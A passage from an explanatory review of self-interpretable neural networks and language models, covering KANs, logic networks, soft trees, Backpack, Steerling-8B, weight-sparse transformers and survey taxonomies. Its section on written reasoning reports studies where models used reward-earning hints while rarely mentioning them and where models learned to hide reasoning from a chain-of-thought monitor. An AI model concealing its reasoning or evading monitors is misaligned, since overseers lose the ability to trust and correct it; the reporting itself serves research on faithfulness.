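A KAN can predict well with curves that match no simple function. Bagrow and Bongard (2025) trained one on sin(x)/x in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. It was accurate, but its curves looked nothing like a sine or 1/x. They define *symbolic fidelity* as the share of active curves that a short formula can match within a set tolerance. This network's symbolic fidelity was 0 percent.

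Bagrow and Bongard's alternative builds each curve from a list of candidates, such as x, sin x, 1/x and a spline. Every candidate has a gate that training can open or close, and each open gate adds to the loss. The network can keep the spline where no formula fits. This design scored 100 percent for symbolic fidelity on sin(x)/x. In other tests it generally scored higher than standard KANs and was often much smaller. The score depends on which functions count as simple, and it favors networks trained with a similar list. Bagrow and Bongard also warn that readable curves can still combine into a cumbersome formula.

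### Learning an equation directly

Other networks have the form of an equation from the start. GINN-LP is designed for sums of terms in which variables are multiplied, divided or raised to powers. Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², has a single term of this kind. It gives the force between two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r. A block of the network takes the logarithm of each input, forms a weighted sum and applies the exponential function:

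exp(w₁ ln q₁ + w₂ ln q₂ + w₃ ln r) = q₁^w₁ · q₂^w₂ · r^w₃.

If training sets the weights to 1, 1 and −2, the block computes q₁q₂/r², and the weight on its output is k. For charges of 2 and 3 at a distance of 2, the block outputs 1.5. A law with several terms needs several blocks, which the network adds as it grows.

The exponents are the weights, so nobody has to guess which function a curve resembles. However, the network can express a narrower range of formulas. Logarithms require positive inputs, so the signs of the charges need separate treatment, and a short sum of such terms cannot exactly represent a sine. With noisy data, a weight may also end up at −1.97, and a person has to decide whether to read it as −2.

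### Logic that gradients can train

A rule for the western grebe might read "long white neck and not ear tufts". A computer can't train such a rule by gradient as long as every condition is simply true or false. Differentiable logic replaces the logical operations with arithmetic on values between 0 and 1:

- "x and y" becomes xy.
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy.
- "not x" becomes 1 − x.

When every value is 0 or 1, these formulas give the same results as ordinary logic. If the value is 0.8 for the neck and 0.1 for the tufts, the rule gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72, and a small change in either value changes the result.

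To learn which conditions belong in a rule, the network gives each condition xᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. An "and" unit multiplies the factors 1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ). A weight of 0 makes the factor equal to 1, so the condition has no effect, and a weight of 1 makes it equal to xᵢ. A layer of "or" units combines these rules as alternatives. After training, rounding the weights to 0 or 1 turns the units into written rules.

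The arithmetic only approximates logic when the values are fractions. If x is 0.9, "x and x" gives 0.81, although logically it should equal x, or 0.9. Two equivalent ways of writing a rule can therefore give different predictions until the network rounds its inputs as well.

Long conjunctions cause a more serious problem because their product can be close to zero even when every condition is nearly met. Fifty inputs of 0.9, for example, multiply to about 0.005. With fifty inputs of 0.5, which are plausible early in training, the product and its gradient are both around 10⁻¹⁵, so the weights barely change.

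One remedy is to start with small weights. If every weight is 0.1, fifty inputs of 0.5 give 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The Rule-based Representation Learner (2021) instead passes each product v through the function 1/(1 − ln v). The function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and preserves the order of the values in between. For fifty inputs of 0.5 with weights of 1, the output is 0.028, and the gradient for each input is about 0.0016.

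Rounding a trained network's weights can also change its predictions. The Rule-based Representation Learner therefore measures its error with rounded weights during training and uses an unrounded copy only to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training then reduces the errors of the same rules that a person reads at the end.

### Logic gates and rules over concepts

Networks of learned logic gates avoid long products by giving each unit only two inputs. Two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 gates, such as "and", "or" and "exactly one". During training, each unit outputs a weighted mixture of all 16, and afterwards it keeps the gate with the largest weight. The finished network is a digital circuit that runs very fast. Every gate has an exact meaning, but a circuit of thousands of gates is no easier to follow than an ordinary network.

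Rules are more useful to a reader when their inputs are concepts. Unlike a linear head, a rule head on a concept bottleneck can express "exactly one of a and b", as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". If the head receives only "yes" or "no" for each concept, the encoder also can't pass hidden information through the decimals of a concept's score, as the "has wings" unit did for sparrows and finches.

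Some designs, such as the Deep Concept Reasoner, generate a new rule for every image. A network takes the concepts' vectors as input and selects which concepts the rule includes and which it negates. The rule is a short explanation, but the network that produces it is opaque. As with coefficients that depend on the input, the rule for one image of a grebe may not apply to another.

### Trees with soft branches

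Neural decision trees use gradual splits, as ProtoTree does, but each node computes its split from a weighted sum of its inputs instead of the similarity to a prototype. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities across all leaves, with each leaf weighted by the share of the input that reaches it.

A person would rather follow one path, but that path may lead to a different answer. Suppose a tree has a single test and two leaves:

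| Leaf | Share of the input | Western grebe | Horned grebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Weighted average | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The soft tree predicts horned grebe, while hard routing predicts western grebe because it follows only the left branch. In a deeper tree, other paths can contribute much of the prediction even when each test is confident. After ten tests with a probability of 0.9 each, the most likely path carries only 35 percent of the weight.

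Developers can make the tests steeper during training so that the shares approach 0 and 1. The hard tree then agrees more closely with the soft one, but the gradients away from the thresholds shrink and training slows down. Readability also depends on what each node tests. A weighted sum of 200 features is hard to interpret, unlike a simple test such as "Is the neck white?"

### Layers as steps of a known algorithm

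A network's architecture can also follow an existing algorithm, with each layer carrying out one step. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, point out that the trained network may not follow that algorithm. Ordinary training can move the weights to values that have no clear relation to it.

Zhang and colleagues test a remedy on images of textures. Their network starts as an exact copy of the scattering transform, an algorithm that measures patterns at different scales and in different directions. The transform filters the image, takes absolute values, repeats these steps and averages the results over large areas. Training then adjusts the filters, with an optional penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones. They also prove that, under a stability condition, keeping the weights close to their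 original values limits how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images.

With very little training data, this network was more accurate than the fixed algorithm, the same network with random starting weights, and another trainable scattering network. On photographs of materials, the least texture-like of the four datasets, the other scattering network overtook it as the amount of data grew. The trained filters still looked like those of the original algorithm, but training allows the network to combine color channels that the algorithm processes separately, so the original description holds only approximately. That description is also in terms of averages of filtered images, which mean more to a specialist in signal processing than to someone who wants to know why the network classified a photograph as linen.

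### When a readable form becomes unreadable

The most obvious limit on reading a network as an equation is its number of parts. The KAN that recovered exp(sin(πx) + y²) had three curves after pruning. One of the smaller KANs that Hashimoto and colleagues used on Skyrmions has three inputs, four hidden layers of 16 units and four outputs, which makes 880 curves. They hope such curves might reveal an exact formula, but nobody could find it by looking at 880 plots. Even a single plot is hard to interpret beyond the first layer, because the curve's input is a sum of other curves and usually has no name.

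Trees and rule lists with hard routing remain easier to follow than KANs as they grow. A KAN generally uses all its curves for every input, while a hard tree sends each input down a single path. A hard tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, but a reader needs only ten tests to follow one prediction. Checking the whole tree for faults would still mean going through all 1,024 paths.

A short rule is also useless if its inputs are single pixels or other meaningless quantities. A rule over concepts is readable, but it gives the wrong reason for a prediction if a concept unit detects something other than the concept it is named after.

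## Can large language models be built to explain themselves?

Researchers have built language models that divide each word's score among thousands of concepts, and others in which a person can trace a computation connection by connection. The largest model with named concepts has 8 billion parameters, but its published scores don't show how much of a prediction the named concepts account for. The traceable models are much smaller and handle only simple tasks.

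### Why text is harder than birds

A language model is a classifier that runs once for each token it writes. Each time, it reads the text so far, scores every token in its vocabulary and adds one to the text. A bird classifier chooses once among 200 species, whereas a language model writing a 300-token answer chooses 300 times among 50,000 or more tokens. An explanation of one choice, such as why "the" came next, seldom answers the reader's question, such as why the model recommended a certain drug.

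Text can also be about anything, so no fixed list of concepts can cover it all. Guide Labs trained its Steerling-8B model on 11 billion short passages with a list of 33,732 concepts. Labeling every passage for every concept by hand would take about 370 trillion yes-or-no judgments, compared with 1.3 million for the bird photographs.

The last step of a language model is usually linear, which makes the problem easier. A transformer turns the text into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, and the score of token y is the product h · W_y, where W_y is a vector for that token. If a designer can write h as a sum of readable parts, they can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to every score.

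### Sense vectors

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, build h from the words in the text. Each word in the vocabulary has 16 learned vectors, called sense vectors, that stay the same in every sentence. The model computes

h = Σ (weight of sense s of word j) × (sense vector s of word j),

summed over all senses of all words so far. An ordinary transformer reads the text and sets the weights, which can't be negative.

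Suppose the text is "The CEO believes that" and one sense of "CEO" raises the score of "he" by 2 relative to "she". If the transformer gives this sense a weight of 0.5, the sense adds 1 to the difference between the two scores, which multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 2.7. Deleting the sense removes that factor. The weight may differ in another sentence, but the sense still raises the scores of the same words in the same proportions.

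The senses specialize without labels. For "science", one sense gives high scores to words such as "fiction" and "denial", and another to "replication" and "citation". These senses aren't dictionary meanings. Each one scores every word in the vocabulary, so a list of its top words describes it only partly.

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that sets the weights. It predicted web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters and did better on a test of long-distance context, but it did worse on a test of English grammar, with 76.3 percent accuracy to the ordinary transformer's 81.9 percent. Backpacks need several senses per word. In a smaller model, perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 38.6 with one sense per word and 26.0 with 16.

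Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many job titles carried a gender stereotype. Before any change, the more likely pronoun was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Deleting sense 10 lowered the ratio to 2.88, and reducing it by an amount tuned for each job lowered the ratio to 2.16. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. These tests used simple sentences with a single job title.

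Sense vectors avoid one weakness of attention heat maps, because the vector for "film" can't absorb information from the word "dull". However, the choice of weights is opaque. In "not a good film", the transformer has to detect the negation and shift weight to other senses, and the explanation lists the new weights but not the reason for them. Hewitt and colleagues point out that with enough independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex transformer could use them as arbitrary building blocks. They answer the question of whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable with "No, but we believe no architecture is". They were unable to test larger models.

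### Concept bottlenecks and narrow experts

CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck language model from 2025, passes text through named concepts and an unnamed side channel. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes how adversarial training removes information about the concepts from the side channel. A second network learns to predict the concepts from the channel, while the model learns to make those predictions fail. Changing a named concept then has more effect, because the side channel no longer holds a copy of the old value.

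There are only a few concepts. For news articles, according to Madsen and colleagues, they are categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Knowing that an article is about sport determines almost none of its wording, so most of the text must come from the unnamed channel. A user can steer the topic but learns little about why the model wrote a particular sentence.

Mixture-of-experts models divide the network instead of the hidden state. A layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Ordinary models of this type have few experts, and their routers learn to spread the work evenly, so one expert may handle many unrelated subjects. MONET, also from 2025, has enough experts that each can specialize. It builds each expert by pairing one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, which gives 262,144 possible experts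 per layer. Its developers trained models of up to 4.1 billion parameters and could weaken a model's knowledge of one subject by switching off the experts associated with that subject.

Experts that share a half also share whatever that half computes, so the number of experts overstates how separate they are. Gao and colleagues add that having so many experts makes training sensitive to the router, which may leave some experts almost unused. The design also doesn't give any expert a meaning, so someone has to look at the tokens that activate an expert and propose a name for it.

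### Models with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simplify the network itself. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. The team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, so it can't easily mix concepts. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

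To explain a behavior, the researchers look for the smallest set of neurons and channels that can still produce it. An algorithm freezes as many of them as possible at their average values while keeping the model able to perform a simple task. Across 20 such tasks, the remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps:

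1. At the opening mark, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the output of the "any mark" neuron to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Keeping only such circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and deleting them from an otherwise intact model severely damaged it.

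A circuit for nested lists passed a harder test by predicting errors that nobody had yet observed. Few explanations in this field have passed a test of this kind. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly outputs two closing brackets. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, so the model should fail. The model did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in a comment could make it close a flat list with two brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

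Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. Each of the three circuits they studied in detail took a researcher about a day. For more complex tasks, the concepts were still spread over several nodes.

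They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match the computations of an already trained ordinary model, along with maps that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" value in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

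A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Explaining individual weights matters because a weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one task may not hold for another.

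Weight-sparse models meet the causal criterion for self-interpretability because their readable parts carry out the computation. But Ji and colleagues require a self-interpretable model to output an explanation with each prediction, and weight-sparse models don't. A person has to extract the circuit and work out what it does.

### Steerling-8B: three parts of a hidden state

Steerling-8B comes closer to an explanation on demand. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 mask markers and replaces them one at a time, beginning with the token it is most confident about. Before each choice, a concept module splits the hidden state into three parts:

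h = k + u + ε.

The part k is a weighted sum of vectors for the 33,732 known concepts, which have names. The part u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without names. The remainder is ε. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for any token.

Because the last step is linear, each token's score splits in the same way. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the score of "Canberra" is

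0.4 (known) + 3.1 (unknown) + 0.5 (remainder) = 4.0.

The 0.4 splits further into contributions from single concepts, such as "Australian geography".

The three parts always add up to h, whatever the concepts are, because ε is defined as h − k − u. Anyone could split the hidden state of any language model this way with random vectors. The exact sum therefore doesn't ensure that the concepts match their names or that the known part is large, and the explanation is informative only if both are true.

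### Where the names come from

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built one with other language models. The system, called Atlas, works in three stages:

1. It cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model attaches about 10 to 15 tags to each. This produces some 14 million different tags.
2. It groups similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discards about 17,000 incoherent ones, has a language model name the rest and merges near-duplicates.
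3. It trains a smaller model to assign the concepts and uses that model to label all 11 billion passages.

The labels become less relevant at the last stage. Another language model rated the labels' relevance to their passages from 1 to 5, where 2 means a concept is at least minimally present. Concepts from the second stage averaged 3.50, and those the smaller model assigned in the last stage averaged 2.94.

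Nine annotators also read lists of words typical of each concept's passages, without seeing the concept's name. They judged that 55 percent of the lists they rated formed a recognizable concept and 17 percent were incoherent or noisy. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fit the words for 34 concepts. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged at most 2.72.

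This study shows that many names fit the labeled text, but it doesn't show that the units inside Steerling-8B respond to the same thing. To test this, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each known concept's vector raises most, and a language model rated how well they match the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 before Steerling-8B learned to follow instructions and 3.81 afterwards, so the tokens match the names fairly well on average. However, the rating can't detect leakage.

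### Training the three parts

The main loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens. Three more shape the concept module:

- The concept loss trains the known concepts. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines its estimates for the hidden tokens in it. If a concept has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78.
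- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply what the correctly labeled known concepts leave out, which shrinks the remainder.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

Training also randomly drops the remainder to keep the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, the model at first receives the labeled concepts instead of its own estimates, much as Koh and colleagues trained their heads on true concept values. In a trial with a smaller model, the match between vectors and names reached about 3.7 when labels continued to replace half of the estimates, but stalled near 2.6 when the model switched entirely to its own. Steerling-8B switched only in a later phase of training, and its vectors still matched the names afterward.

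The independence loss was less successful. The measured overlap between the known and unknown parts was 1.55 before instruction training and 2.86 after. Overlap makes the split harder to interpret because the same information can count toward either part.

### Tracing and steering an answer

When Steerling-8B writes a passage, a user can ask which concepts contributed most to it, which words of the prompt mattered and which training passages are similar.

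The concept ranking adds up each concept's contributions over the tokens in the passage. Most concepts are topics, which limits what the ranking can explain. "Australian geography" presumably raises the scores of both "Sydney" and "Canberra", so it may explain why the model named an Australian city but not why it chose Canberra. To explain that choice, a reader would have to compare the contributions to both words, and the difference might lie entirely in the unnamed parts. The ranking also starts from the final hidden state and leaves out the 32 transformer layers that computed it.

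The method rates each word in the prompt by gradually moving its vector from that of the mask marker to that of the actual word and adding up the effect on the score. The mask is a better stand-in for a missing word than LIME's blacked-out patches are for missing parts of an image, because the model was trained with masks throughout. But it was never trained on blends of a mask and a word, so the steps in between are still unfamiliar.

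The search for training passages reports similarity only. Madsen and colleagues state plainly that it does not establish that a passage caused the output.

Users can also steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in its upper layers. After the main phase of training this worked poorly, and about a third of the tested concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such additions. A language model rated the results for 72 concepts on two scales from 0 to 2:

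| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before the extra training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, before the extra training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering makes the concept more prominent than prompting does, but the text reads less well, and the combined score is about the same. Successful steering doesn't confirm the contributions the model lists, because the added vector passes through further opaque layers. A direct check would change a concept in the final sum, where the effect is exact by design.

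### How much passes through the unnamed parts?

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by what they call concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|).

For Steerling-8B, this was 87.6 percent before instruction training and 89.3 percent after. The remainder is therefore roughly a tenth of the total, and results from smaller models suggest that its share shrinks with more training.

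However, the measure counts the unknown concepts as explained. In the Canberra example, it equals (0.4 + 3.1) / 4.0 = 87.5 percent, although the known concepts supply only 10 percent of the score. It would be the same if the known and unknown parts were swapped. The average share of the known concepts is therefore at most the reported 89.3 percent, and could be far lower. Under Madsen and colleagues' own definition, the variables in an explanation need accurate human descriptions, which the unknown concepts don't have when training ends. A separate figure for the known part would be the most useful addition to their results.

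In a trial with a smaller model, removing the remainder raised concept contribution to 100 percent by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from about 36 to 31 percent. Three quarters of the concepts still had no names.

### Scale and benchmark results

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its main training phase ran for about three weeks on 320 GPUs. The concept module makes up about 4 percent of its parameters. The table compares its average benchmark scores with those of openly available models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The two columns cover different sets of benchmarks.

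| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version beats two of these models but scores well below the others. After instruction training, it beats only LLaMA 2 and trails the three strongest by at least 18 points. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so Steerling-8B is far behind current ones. Still, it shows that a concept module can work in a model with billions of parameters, while the largest Backpack model had 170 million.

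### Does written reasoning count?

Most current language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read and, unlike the explanations from the designs above, covers a whole answer instead of one token. It would qualify as a self-explanation if the answer depended on it in the way a reader would expect.

For example, a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408". If someone changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue, the answer should become 418. If it is still 408, the model got the answer some other way. The model reads the question as well as its own reasoning, so it can work out the answer directly from the question. Madsen and colleagues conclude that written reasoning fails their agreement condition, since ordinary training doesn't ensure that the text reflects the computation.

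*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested edits of this kind. How much the models depended on the text varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less. The models tested had not been trained specifically to reason at length.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favors a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In another experiment, models learned to exploit hints that earned them a reward for wrong answers. They used the hints almost every time but, in most settings, mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. The written steps may still have affected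 the answers, but they often left out a hint that had changed them.

A model can more easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning if it can use the hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder, so that models had to work through several steps to use them. The reasoning then revealed what the models were doing. Models could learn to hide this, but only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions written by people or repeated training against the monitor that read their reasoning.

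Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy on problems that a model can't solve without it, and least trustworthy when a simple cue is enough to determine the answer. If a model is biased by an applicant's name, the name is such a cue, so the written reasoning may not reveal that bias to a reader checking for unfair treatment. Both 2025 studies used models that have since been replaced, so their percentages may not apply to current ones.

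A designer could make the answer depend on the reasoning by ensuring that the part of the model that gives the answer receives only the reasoning, not the question. But the reasoning could then carry the answer in coded form, as the selected passage can in rationale models, which use the same arrangement.

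## How do surveys classify self-interpretable networks?

Surveys classify self-interpretable networks either by what their explanations consist of or by the design feature that makes them interpretable. The two broadest surveys use different approaches, so they often put the same network in unrelated categories. Surveys of single families differ on which models belong to the family. These choices also determine which papers a survey counts, so interest in prototypes can appear to fall in one survey and rise in another. Two papers from 2026 instead describe many designs in a common notation, which resolves some of these differences but cannot show whether a concept matches its name.

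### Five forms of explanation

Earlier reviews covered parts of the subject. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee reviewed interpretable designs in 2021, mainly for convolutional networks, a common type of image network. In 2022, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues reviewed interpretable machine learning as a whole and set out ten "grand challenges", from sparse decision trees to neural networks that reason from cases. Ji and colleagues considered reviews of this kind too broad to examine self-interpretable networks systematically. Their own survey sorts the networks into five families by the form of the explanation:

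| Family | What the explanation shows | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much each feature contributed | Coefficients that multiply features; scores that add up; a mixture of both |
| Function | Curves or a formula | Layers of one-variable functions; learned equations |
| Concept | Properties behind the prediction | How a network represents, organizes and learns its concepts |
| Prototype | Learned cases that resemble the input | How a network represents and organizes its prototypes and ties them to real examples |
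| Rule | Logical conditions | Logical operators as units; constraints that make rules easy to extract; networks that generate rules; neural trees |

The subdivisions of the attribution, function and rule families are types of model, while those of the concept and prototype families are aspects that every model in the family has. Ji and colleagues list 26 concept models in a table, with an entry for each aspect. Seventeen keep their concepts in a flat list, four add something to the list, such as a side channel or a memory of past corrections, and five use a hierarchy or a graph. Ji and colleagues classify stochastic concept bottleneck models as flat, although these models were designed to capture how concepts vary together. That property appears only in the table's column on human corrections.

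The attribution family is the most informative part of the scheme, because it treats several designs as the same sum with input-dependent coefficients. They differ in how they restrict those coefficients:

- Self-explaining networks keep the coefficients close to the gradient.
- Attention requires non-negative coefficients that sum to one.
- Rationale models allow only 0 or 1, usually with a limit on the number of 1s.
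- B-cos networks build the coefficients up layer by layer from bounded factors.

An attention heat map and a selected passage are therefore the same kind of explanation under different restrictions. For the review "dull film", attention might give the words weights of 0.12 and 0.88, while a selector must keep or drop each word.

The mixed type of attribution multiplies a coefficient by a learned score. Ji and colleagues give the example of SSCN, which predicts a job's salary as a weighted average of the values of its required skills. The weights depend on the job, so a reader can see both what a skill is worth and how much it matters for that job.

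Ji and colleagues also review how the five families are used for images, text, graphs and deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. An explanation of an agent can cover which inputs influenced it, how it estimated future rewards, or the policy by which it chooses actions. AlphaStock, for example, highlights the financial indicators behind a decision to buy or sell, while other agents learn a policy written as a symbolic expression.

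### Five design principles for language models

Gao and colleagues survey designs for language models and ask which feature of the design makes a model readable. They distinguish five principles and name a cost or difficulty for each:

- Functional transparency means that every operation has a clear mathematical meaning, as in additive models, B-cos networks and KANs. These designs may be less expressive and slower to train.
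- Concept alignment ties units to properties that people can name, as in concept bottleneck models. This can limit what the model represents or require extra labels.
- Representational decomposability splits the hidden state into parts that someone can change separately, as in Backpack language models. It is hard to enforce without extensive supervision.
- Explicit modularization divides the network into experts and uses a router to choose among them, as in MONET. The router complicates training.
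- Latent sparsity induction pushes an otherwise ordinary network to use few connections or pathways, as in weight-sparse transformers. Strong sparsity can make the model harder to train and less capable.

Some of their examples fit the principle they are listed under less obviously. Codebook Features, listed under concept alignment, approximates each hidden state with a few vectors from a learned codebook. Nobody chooses the meaning of these vectors beforehand, so any alignment with human concepts has to emerge in training. CoCoMix, an example of decomposability, trains a language model to predict concept values along with the next token and inserts those values among its hidden states. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, so the explanations depend on that autoencoder's quality.

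The principle of latent sparsity stretches the definition furthest, because it includes gated linear units. Such a unit computes

(xW) × σ(xV),

where σ squeezes each gate value into the range from 0 to 1. If the left side produces 5 and the gate is 0.02, the unit passes on 0.1. Gao and colleagues argue that gates encourage separate pathways for different inputs, though they acknowledge that gates don't enforce strict sparsity. But many ordinary language models, including the LLaMA series, use gates of this kind, and few people would call those models self-interpretable. A gate can suppress a quantity without anyone knowing what the quantity means.

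### The same models in both schemes

Placing the same models in both schemes shows how little the categories correspond:

| Model | Ji and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | Attribution | Functional transparency |
| B-cos network | Attribution and hybrid | Functional transparency |
| KAN | Function | Functional transparency |
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept | Concept alignment |
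| ProtoPNet | Prototype | Not listed |
| ProtoTree | Prototype, rule and hybrid | Not listed |
| Backpack | Not listed | Representational decomposability |
| MONET | Not listed | Explicit modularization |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Not listed | Latent sparsity |

Only concept bottlenecks have a clear counterpart. Functional transparency combines models that produce quite different explanations, such as one curve per feature, a heat map or a physical formula. Ji and colleagues' distinction between those explanations is more helpful for choosing a model, while the drawbacks that Gao and colleagues list are probably more relevant for designing a language model.

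The gaps have different causes. Backpack models would fit Ji and colleagues' attribution family because a Backpack's output is a weighted sum of sense vectors. Expert modules and sparse connections don't fit naturally into that survey's classification because they are ways of building a network and don't determine what explanation a reader sees. Weight-sparse transformers also appeared after the survey. Gao and colleagues have no principle for prototypes or rules, although both can be applied to text. For example, ProSeNet, which Ji and colleagues describe, rates a review by comparing it with learned examples of positive and negative reviews.

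Both surveys acknowledge that their categories overlap. Gao and colleagues assign each model to the principle that most directly makes it interpretable. Ji and colleagues can list a model in several categories, so ProtoTree appears among the prototype networks, the neural trees and the hybrids. Their other hybrids include PGIB, which selects part of a graph, such as a molecule, and compares that part with prototypes, and CAT, which fits polynomials to concepts. They consider such combinations largely unexplored.

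### What counts as a concept model?

The surveys of concept-based models define their subject differently. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: A Survey*, use the broadest definition, with four types of concept:

- Symbolic concepts are properties that people define, such as "hooked beak".
- Unsupervised concept bases are groups of similar examples that a network finds by itself, such as green birds.
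- Prototypes are training examples or parts of them.
- Textual concepts come from descriptions of a class, often written by a language model.

They also distinguish three things an explanation can show: how a concept relates to a class, which unit of the network represents the concept, and what the concept looks like in the input. On this account, ProtoPNet is a concept model because matching a bird's beak is a higher-level reason than a set of pixels. Their taxonomy also includes post-hoc methods.

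*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers only concept bottleneck models. It excludes ProtoPNet because that model compares inputs with examples instead of predicting explicit concepts, and it excludes self-explaining neural networks because their learned units need not match anything a person can name. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) also leaves out prototypes, but treats self-explaining networks as the founding example of unsupervised concept learning. Ji and colleagues classify self-explaining networks as attribution models, Gao and colleagues as functionally transparent models, and Sinha and Zhang as concept models.

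Knab and colleagues reviewed more than 100 works and describe each model by four modules: the input, the concepts, the output and the training procedure. Within the concept module, they separate *semantics* (the choice of concepts and their meanings) from *grounding* (how the model learns to detect them). For example, a language model might propose "red eye" as a useful concept for grebes, which is semantics, and CLIP might then score how well each photograph matches the phrase, which is grounding.

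Separating the choice of concepts from their grounding helps to locate errors. Better labels can correct a model that learned its concepts from poor ones, but if a relevant concept is missing, the list of concepts has to change. Debole and colleagues tested grounding alone when they compared automatic labels with expert ones, because they gave every model the experts' list. Knab and colleagues criticize a rival survey of 36 works for mixing design choices with evaluation criteria and open challenges, which makes such comparisons difficult.

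Sinha and Zhang organize the literature by type of weakness. For models trained on concept labels, they discuss five: leakage, concept predictions poorly tied to what the image shows, the assumption that concepts are independent, fragility under small changes to the input, and corrections with unpredictable effects. As evidence of the second, they cite a study in which bottleneck models still predicted a concept after researchers completely masked the part of the image that showed it.

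They also describe attacks that change a model's concepts while leaving its predicted label the same. An attacker can erase a concept from the explanation, introduce a false one, or do both. For example, an erasure attack on a medical model could remove "bone spurs" from the stated reasons without changing the arthritis grade, so someone who monitored only the grades would not notice.

A table in their survey rates ten designs on six criteria. The best-rated design meets four, and the original concept bottleneck meets none. The ratings are yes-or-no, so they don't show how well a design meets a criterion. The survey also makes the questionable claim that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with yes-or-no concept values than with continuous ones. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the same study as showing that continuous values let extra information through, which is more plausible because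 a yes-or-no value can carry at most one bit.

### How the surveys chose their papers

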